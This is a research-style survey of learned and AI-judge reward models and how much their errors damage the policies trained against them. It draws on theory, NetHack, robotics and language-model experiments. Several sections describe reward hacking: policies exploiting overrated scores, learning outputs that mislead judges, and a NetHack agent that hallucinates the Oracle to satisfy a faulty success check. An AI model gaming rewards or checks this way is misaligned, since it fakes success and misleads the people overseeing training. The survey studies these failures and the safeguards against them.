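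A small mean error does give a guarantee if the data cover everything well enough. Suppose each option makes up at least a share $d$ of the data. An error of size $x$ on one option then adds at least $dx$ to the mean error $\varepsilon$, so no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/d$, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{d\,(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $d$ is 0.005 and there is only one step, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the bound is 4. This is useless because rewards run from 0 to 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the judge would need a mean error of 0.00025, a fortieth of its current mean error.

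*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves the general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the data give every state and action some probability, a low enough expected error guarantees a small loss of true reward. But for any fixed expected error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a very bad policy.

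In practice, $d$ is often zero. For example, most of the screens NetHack could produce will never appear in any training data. A guarantee would then have to come from how the judge generalises, and a judge that knows little about the domain has less to generalise from.

### How hard the training pushes

The policy in the example goes straight to the judge's highest score. Developers often hold it back with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With the usual penalty, the best policy picks option $x$ with probability

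$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta\hat r(x)}$$

where $\hat r(x)$ is the judge's score and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the starting policy picks the options as often as they appear in the data, the averages come out as follows.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking C | Judge's reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 29.5% | 1.27 | 0.68 |
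| 6 | 76.5% | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The judge's reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises a little and then collapses. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on the cases where the reward is much too high, even if it is accurate on average.

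*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound that includes this pressure. Measured on the objective with the penalty, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times K\times\mathrm{Var}(\hat r-r)$$

The variance in the bound is that of the judge's error on the data. $K$ is the largest ratio of how often a policy picks an option to how often that option appears in the data, taken over the policies that are best for the true reward, the judge's reward and every blend of the two. In the example, the variance is about 0.02 at every penalty. At $\beta=2$, $K$ is about 9 and the bound is 0.19. At $\beta=10$, $K$ is about 199 and the bound is nearly 20. The judge is the same in both cases, so whether it is accurate enough depends on how far the policy will move from the data.

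Choosing among a few attempts applies much less optimization pressure. If the starting policy makes five attempts and the judge picks one, C wins only 2.5 per cent of the time and the average true reward is 0.97. With 500 attempts, C wins 92 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.08. In general, according to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the winner of $n$ attempts scores at least as high as a single attempt with probability $n/(n+1)$, while the loss in true reward can grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$ times the reward model's error. The best-of-five results for AgentRM are therefore weak evidence that its judge could be used safely to train a policy.

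### When an error counts as reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two rewards with totals $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

so that an improvement by one measure can be a decline by the other. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns rewards only for the attic and bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms that it prefers is worse for the owner. If it earns rewards only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would disagree.

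The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but a policy can also choose among actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions with any probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, then outside those two cases some shift will raise the total under one reward and lower it under the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, though for a finite set of policies there are always some useful unhackable pairs of rewards.

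Almost every learned reward is hackable in this sense, including one that is within 0.05 of the true reward everywhere, even though optimizing it would lose at most a tenth of the possible reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold. Given a learned reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, it counts the result of training as reward hacking if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this threshold is less strict. In the three-option example, with the starting policy as the base, training at $\beta=2$ is an improvement and training at $\beta=4$ is reward hacking.

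Applying this threshold requires a way to measure true reward, so an unfamiliar domain still needs an expert or a reliable check. The threshold is also very low when the base policy almost never succeeds, so a trained policy that mostly exploits the judge's mistakes can pass by succeeding slightly more often.

### Adding the judge to a true reward

The progress function that GPT-4o wrote for robot tasks was an example of using a judge in a way that keeps its errors from changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a true reward and add

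$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, can be any bounded estimate of how good a state is, such as a judge's estimate of progress. Over a whole run, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every later $\Phi(s_t)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum depends only on where the run started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

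Suppose the judge wrongly gives a dead end a potential of 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that enters it from a state with potential 0.5 gains $0.99\times2-0.5=1.48$. Each further step it stays there earns $0.99\times2-2=-0.02$. If it stays forever, these penalties add up to $-1.98$ after discounting, so its total is $-0.5$, the same as for any other route from that starting state. Other forms of progress reward lack this protection. One early program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect the reward repeatedly.

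Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that estimate each action's long-run value, shaping the reward with a potential leads to the same updates as using that potential to set the initial estimates. When a judge supplies the potential, its errors therefore act as errors in the initial estimates, which experience corrects.

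This correction can take a long time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee is that the solution stays the same, not that shaping speeds up learning. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) found that a standard algorithm did worse on simulated robot tasks with potentials added than with the original reward. They attribute this partly to the change in the scale of the rewards.

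Real training runs also end after a finite number of steps, $H$. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the discounted shaping rewards then sum to $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$, so a policy can gain by finishing in a state that the judge overrates. Setting the final potential to zero removes the first term.

The protection is lost when the judge is the only source of reward. Without the true reward, every policy earns $-\Phi(s_0)$ and there is nothing to learn. If the developer keeps the final potential, the best policy ends in the states the judge rates highest, including those it rates highly by mistake. Other forms of reward might teach the policy something, but *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding any of them to the true reward can change the best policy unless we know more about the environment.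 (Multiplying the true reward by a positive number is also harmless.) Motif's reward doesn't have the potential form, so the guarantee doesn't hold even when that reward is combined with NetHack's own.

In an unfamiliar domain, it therefore makes sense to find a reliable measure of success before improving the judge. A chemical plant could use a laboratory test of each finished batch as the true reward and a judge's estimate of progress as the potential. A poor judge might waste many batches, but it wouldn't change which way of running the plant scores best. However, no potential can correct a test that measures success wrongly. In Motif's Oracle task, for example, the success check itself accepted a hallucination.

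### Why the labels should follow the policy

Cheng and colleagues also let a judge do more than shaping allows. Their method takes a guess $h(s)$ of the best long-run reward available from each state, and trains the policy with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At $\lambda=1$ the guess has no effect. At lower values, the policy looks less far ahead and relies on the guess for the rest. This can make learning much faster, but errors in the guess now affect which policy is best. If the guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, apart from a constant, this costs at most

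$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\varepsilon$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 35 times $\varepsilon$ at $\lambda=0.95$ and 2,550 times $\varepsilon$ at $\lambda=0.5$.

A more detailed bound in the same paper shows that guessing too low does harm in states the best policy visits, while guessing too high does harm in states the policy being trained visits. The latter states change during training, and a judge may be right about the situations a beginner gets into but badly wrong about the ones a better player reaches.

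Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues apply this argument to AI feedback and conclude that the reward model will become "stale" unless it is updated with data from the current policy (on-policy data). Their NetHack results are consistent with this. They replaced Motif's rule about repeated messages with a prompt that compared short sequences and discouraged repetition. The prompt worked about as well as the rule when they collected preferences during training, but performance collapsed when they collected them all beforehand. Motif itself did well with a fixed reward model, so on-policy labels are not always necessary. The theory also assumes that the policy still receives the true reward $r$, so it supports the conclusion less directly when the judge provides the only reward.

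In an unfamiliar domain, new labels may not be enough to correct the reward model. It can be wrong because it has no labels for a situation, or because the judge labelled that situation wrongly. Having the same judge label on-policy data fixes only the first problem. If the judge labels a dead end as progress, more of its labels will reinforce that mistake in the reward model. Someone who knows the domain has to check some of the new situations, or the judge needs further fine-tuning as the policy improves.

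Cheng and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to make the guess pessimistic. If the guess never exceeds what the policy could achieve in the reshaped problem, the harm from guessing too high disappears. A pessimistic judge would give low scores to situations it can't assess. Answering "neither" instead pulls those scores towards the middle, so a policy in a bad situation would earn more by moving to one the judge can't assess. Pessimism avoids this, but it may also steer the policy away from a good strategy that is unfamiliar to the judge.

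On-policy data can have gaps too. In an example from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a model initially gives its second-best response twice the probability of the best one. Even with the correct reward, exact training makes the best response extremely rare before it becomes common, while the average reward rises throughout. Labels collected midway through such a run would almost never cover the best response, so it's sensible to include some older or expert data.

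### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

Even a judge that ranks everything correctly can train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that how fast a policy improves when it trains on a reward model's scores depends on reward variance, or how widely the scores differ among the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

If a policy is equally likely to produce two outputs, and their scores are 0.50 and 0.51, the variance of the scores is 0.000025. With scores of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, or 10,000 times as large, although the ranking and accuracy are the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so this minimum is about 22 times longer for the close scores.

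They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained new reward models on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and from an existing dataset. They also made one that was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

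| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which is another reason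 to test a judge on the policy's outputs.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to another's. This could easily happen in an unfamiliar domain. A judge that knows little chemistry might score every half-finished batch at about 50 per cent and every finished one at 100. A policy that never finishes a batch would then learn almost nothing, even if the judge ranked all the batches correctly.

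A developer can check for this without an expert, because the variance depends only on the judge's own scores for situations that the current policy reaches. Low variance is a warning that training will be slow. But high variance doesn't mean the judge is right, since a judge that confidently ranks situations in the wrong order will also have high variance.

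## What happens when a policy is trained against an adapted judge

Training a policy against a judge can expose the judge's mistakes that a held-out test missed. Few researchers have tried this with a judge fine-tuned for a domain missing from its pretraining data. Most experiments instead use questions, games or robot tasks that the judge already partly knew, but they show how particular kinds of judge error affect the policy.

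### What a reward model predicts when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model lacks the relevant knowledge, its output depends largely on the labels of the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. They called an example unfamiliar if it required knowledge that the pretrained model lacked. For trivia questions, they measured this by asking the pretrained model each question 12 times and counting the wrong answers.

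Fine-tuning reduces the model's loss over all the examples. On a familiar example, the model can use what it already knows to link the input to the label. On an unfamiliar one it has little to work with, but it can still reduce the loss by learning which labels such examples usually have. The best blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The input doesn't appear in the formula. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the guess is just the average label. If 80 per cent of the unfamiliar answers in the training data have the label "correct", the model learns to give any unfamiliar answer about an 80 per cent chance of being correct.

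To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer was correct (a reward of 1) or not (0). Half the familiar training examples were correct for both versions, but the unfamiliar ones were all correct for the first and all incorrect for the second. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0. Both started from the same pretrained model, so the difference came from the labels.

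If a judge is fine-tuned on recordings of experts in an unfamiliar domain, and nearly every recording ends well, the judge learns to give unfamiliar situations high scores. A policy trained against that judge will then earn high scores for situations that nobody has checked.

Kang and colleagues also measured the effect on policies trained to write biographies and plot summaries of films and books. The intended reward was 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one, as counted by FActScore, an automated system that checks text against retrieved sources. FActScore was too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so they used it to label a set of responses and trained reward models on those labels.

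The standard reward model was trained on responses written by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that Llama 2 couldn't verify, so the training data included unfamiliar examples with high labels. The other reward model, called conservative, was trained on responses written by Llama 2 7B, the base model for both that reward model and the policy. When Llama 2 lacked information about a person, it usually made things up and its response got a low label. Unfamiliar examples therefore mostly had low labels, without anyone having to pick them out.

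| How the policy was trained | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning policies wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the policy with only supervised fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described it only as a series of short films with puppets.

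These results support the researchers' view that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A policy leaves out true but unfamiliar facts if the reward model scores them too low, but it learns to invent more facts if the reward model scores invented ones too high.

But caution may not explain the whole gain. The policy started as a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so the conservative reward model had also been trained on text much like the policy's own, while the standard one had been trained on text from GPT-3.5. The experiment therefore changed both the reward model's caution and the source of its training text. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any errors it made would affect both.

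Cautious labels would also be little use if the judge couldn't reliably score any of the domain, because it would score everything low and the policy would have nothing to learn from. They work best when the judge can reliably score part of the domain and the policy should be kept out of the rest. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say much about partly familiar inputs.

### The hallucinated Oracle

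A policy can also go wrong when the judge's advice is sensible, as it did when Motif's agent hallucinated the Oracle instead of finding it. The task gives a reward of 50 for reaching this character, who lives more than five levels down, and nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained the agent on this reward combined with Motif's. It succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, but they found from its play that it almost never left the first level.

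The agent first has to survive, possibly for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It kills and eats the mould, then stays near another monster without attacking, even if attacked, until that monster happens to look like the Oracle. The success check tests only what appears to be next to the agent.

An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Surviving that long and killing the mould takes some skill, and the agent learned to fight and stay alive from the judge's reward. Training on the judge's reward alone produced play much like a person's. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each led to reasonable behaviour separately produced bad behaviour when combined.

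Llama 2 knew NetHack fairly well, so this failure is not evidence about the effects of missing knowledge. Fine-tuning the judge on more facts about the game would not have fixed the faulty check. Training with a better judge might even have made the problem worse by making the agent better at reaching the mould.

The researchers wrote the reworded prompt to test how sensitive the method was to wording. It led the agent to the real Oracle, but it doesn't mention hallucination, so it shouldn't be treated as a repair. Game scores were similar with both prompts, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A more dependable fix is to change the check so that success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Motif still performed well in a version of the task with this check, though it succeeded less often.

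### Preferences gathered before training and during it

When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues replaced Motif's rule about repeated messages with a prompt, training on NetHack worked only if they collected preferences while the policy was learning. The reward model also had to read a short sequence of observations, because one that read only single observations could do as badly as one trained on preferences collected beforehand.

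They think the collapse probably happened because the policy changes so often during training. The rule they removed may explain why Motif itself had worked with old labels. The rule cut the reward for each repeat so steeply that the policy gained little from repeating an overrated message. Without it, only the labels could discourage a repetitive habit, and labels gathered before the policy developed the habit are unlikely to cover it.

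The recovery also depended on a judge that could detect that the agent was repeating itself, which takes common sense but hardly any knowledge of NetHack.

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, went further and fine-tuned the judge itself on the policy's outputs. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the judge was one with 32 billion. The policy answered each difficult maths or physics problem 16 times, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B labelled every answer as right or wrong. After balancing the two labels, they had 18,774 examples. They used reinforcement learning to train the judge to write out its reasoning and give a verdict, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

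This judge led to better policies than judges trained on another model's answers. It also did better than GPT-OSS-120B prompted to judge without further training, even though that model had supplied the labels. When the training problems were hard to check and had no reference answers, policies trained against the new judge averaged 43.4 per cent on five maths benchmarks, compared with 36.0 per cent for those trained against a leading conventional reward model. The gap can't be attributed to the choice of training data alone, because the conventional model had only 8 billion parameters and gave scores without reasoning.

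The judge was trained on answers from the initial policy, then stayed fixed while the policy improved. *RLLM* therefore supports training a judge on outputs from the policy it will score, but doesn't test whether to keep collecting labels as that policy changes. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that the judge needed to be considerably more capable than the policy. A larger model usually is more capable in a familiar subject, but it may know as little as the smaller one about an unfamiliar subject.

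### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Choosing a judge by its accuracy on held-out data would save developers a lot of work. Lee and colleagues, who built the RoboReward benchmark, tested whether this accuracy predicts policy success on three simulated robot tasks. They measured one vision-language model's error on held-out episodes before fine-tuning and at several stages of it, then trained policies with each version. Accuracy and the policies' success had a correlation of 0.83, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation in success ($0.83^2\approx0.69$).

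This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but the conditions favoured a strong correlation. The judges ranged from untrained to fully trained, and they learned from the same simulated tasks as the policies. The policies had already learned from demonstrations, which may have kept them close to behaviour that the judges could assess. Choosing between two different judges with similar accuracy is harder. On the real robot arm, the more accurate judge did train better policies, but Lee and colleagues compared only two judges. Of the judges that Wu and colleagues compared in *Large Reward Models*, the one that was best at sorting the frames of successful videos trained the worst policy.

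In the simulations, a policy learned much more slowly from a judge fine-tuned to predict only success or failure than from one fine-tuned to predict progress. Expressing progress as a continuous number or as a score from 1 to 5 made little difference, and both worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward.

In a study published in September 2026, accuracy and usefulness sometimes moved in opposite directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, such as mentioning a particular side effect, and the judge decided which ones an answer met. The reward was

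$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k\max(w_k,0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the importance of criterion $k$ and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge decided that the answer met it and 0 if not. In another version, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the results for the two judges were very different.

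| Judge used in training | Its accuracy with ratings, compared with true or false | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tied rewards. Their training algorithm has the policy answer each question eight times and learns from how the rewards differ. If all eight rewards are equal, it learns nothing from that question. Two answers that partly meet a criterion would both get "false", but might get ratings of 3 and 6. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting. This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that a policy learns slowly when rewards vary little across its own outputs.

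Many of the differences were small. For example, one policy's score on the medical test HealthBench rose from 0.261 to 0.269, with a spread of 0.003 to 0.004 between repeated runs. So the study shows that a modest difference in accuracy can matter less than the form of the answer, not that accuracy is unimportant.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was greatest with the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then follow it. A judge in an unfamiliar domain could easily do the same, so it is worth trying both orders. The weaker judge also accepted more criteria when it assessed them all at once, and Kang and colleagues found that wrongly accepting criteria does more harm than wrongly rejecting them.

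They also used judges without training the policy. In one test, which is close to judging progress, the judge scored unfinished answers by how promising they looked, and the policy continued from the best ones. This helped in most settings, but Llama 3.1 8B scored between 40.5 and 54.8 on the science questions, compared with 55.1 when it answered once. Choosing the best of several finished answers improved the score in all 32 comparisons. A judge's accuracy on finished work may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can judge progress.

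### Policies that mislead their judges

Over-optimisation happens when training continues past the point where a learned reward is still a good guide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised policies against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. In an unfamiliar domain, a developer may have only the smaller model's score, so the policy would appear to improve steadily even after it had started getting worse.

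Having judges reason before they answer has not solved this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies learned to produce outputs that misled judges.

The September results should be read with some care because GPT-OSS-120B marked the final answers, including those of policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. If the two models overrate the same kinds of answer, a policy could improve its marks by producing more of them. Having specialists mark a sample of the answers would help settle whether this happened.

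### How many wrong rewards a policy can tolerate

Some policies learn well even from bad rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, which are rare in typical pretraining data. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the policy's most common wrong answer, so that only that wrong answer earned a reward.

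Most policies did about as well with up to 30 per cent of the labels wrong as they did with correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70 per cent wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on the graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The policies that pretraining had prepared least for their tasks therefore tolerated the fewest wrong labels.

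The way the researchers added the errors probably helps to explain the 70 per cent. A policy that reasons correctly still earns a reward on the other 30 per cent of problems. Because the wrong answers differ from problem to problem, no single bad habit earns more than correct reasoning does, and the policy can earn the remaining rewards only by memorising the wrong answers. A real judge's errors follow patterns. If it overrates any answer that cites a regulation, citing one earns a reward on every problem, and the policy can learn to do so in training even if the judge is right about nearly everything else. A judge with 10 per cent of its labels wrong could then do more damage than the random-looking errors in this experiment did at 30 per cent.

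The policy's tolerance of wrong labels also came from its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of maths, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. It could then learn with 70 per cent of the labels wrong, which the standard instruction-tuned Llama of the same size could not. When the policy is a language model, some of the domain data may be better used to train the policy than the judge. A game-playing network like Motif's starts from random weights, so it lacks this source of tolerance.

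The damage was hard to detect from the training reward. For Llama on maths, the reward curves were nearly the same whatever share of the labels was wrong, because the model learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An **ensemble** scores each situation with several reward models and can then use the lowest score. If three models each have a 10 per cent chance of overrating a situation, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they share the same gap in knowledge, the figure stays near 10 per cent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members had some errors in common. Models with separate pretraining runs made a better ensemble than models that differed only in their fine-tuning. Separate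 runs may help less in an unfamiliar domain, because they may all have left out the same subject.

Agreement is an even weaker safeguard when the policy can produce it itself. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for giving the answer that most of its own attempts gave. This worked only for models specialised in maths. A general Qwen model trained on science improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output so that its attempts always agreed.

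There is better evidence for training the judge to abstain, provided it learns when to do so. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another on the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to questions at random. Only the first abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. To write these labels, a developer therefore has to find out what the model doesn't know, for instance by asking it the same question several times before fine-tuning.

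The reward for abstaining matters too. In another of their experiments, a multiple-choice policy earned 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ on average. The policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but abstained when it earned 0. A judge trained as in *RLLM* earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so it gains nothing by abstaining. If abstaining earned 0.6, the judge would do best to abstain whenever it had less than a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the developer could send those cases to an expert.

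The NetHack recovery and the *RLLM* results support using fresh labels. In *RLLM* the labels came from a larger model, and in Kang and colleagues' work they came from a system that looked facts up. An unfamiliar domain needs a similar outside source of labels. Kang and colleagues point out that training a reward model takes far fewer true labels than training the policy on them directly, which makes it more affordable to get labels from an expert or a laboratory test.

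Of these safeguards, only spot checks against real outcomes would have caught the hallucinated Oracle. The checks should sample the current policy's behaviour, especially whatever scores highest. In the earlier three-option example, ten random examples from the data would include the overrated option C 5 per cent of the time, while ten choices by a policy under moderate training pressure ($\beta=4$) would include it 97 per cent of the time.

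Checks can be partly automatic where some answers are known. Whitehouse and colleagues tracked the policy's accuracy on competition maths problems alongside the judge's reward. Rahman and colleagues advise watching for a training reward that has levelled off while results on separate tests stay flat, since more training is then unlikely to help. Where no such test exists, someone has to look at what the policy is doing. In the Oracle task, a few recorded games would have shown that the agent was reporting success from the wrong floor of the dungeon.
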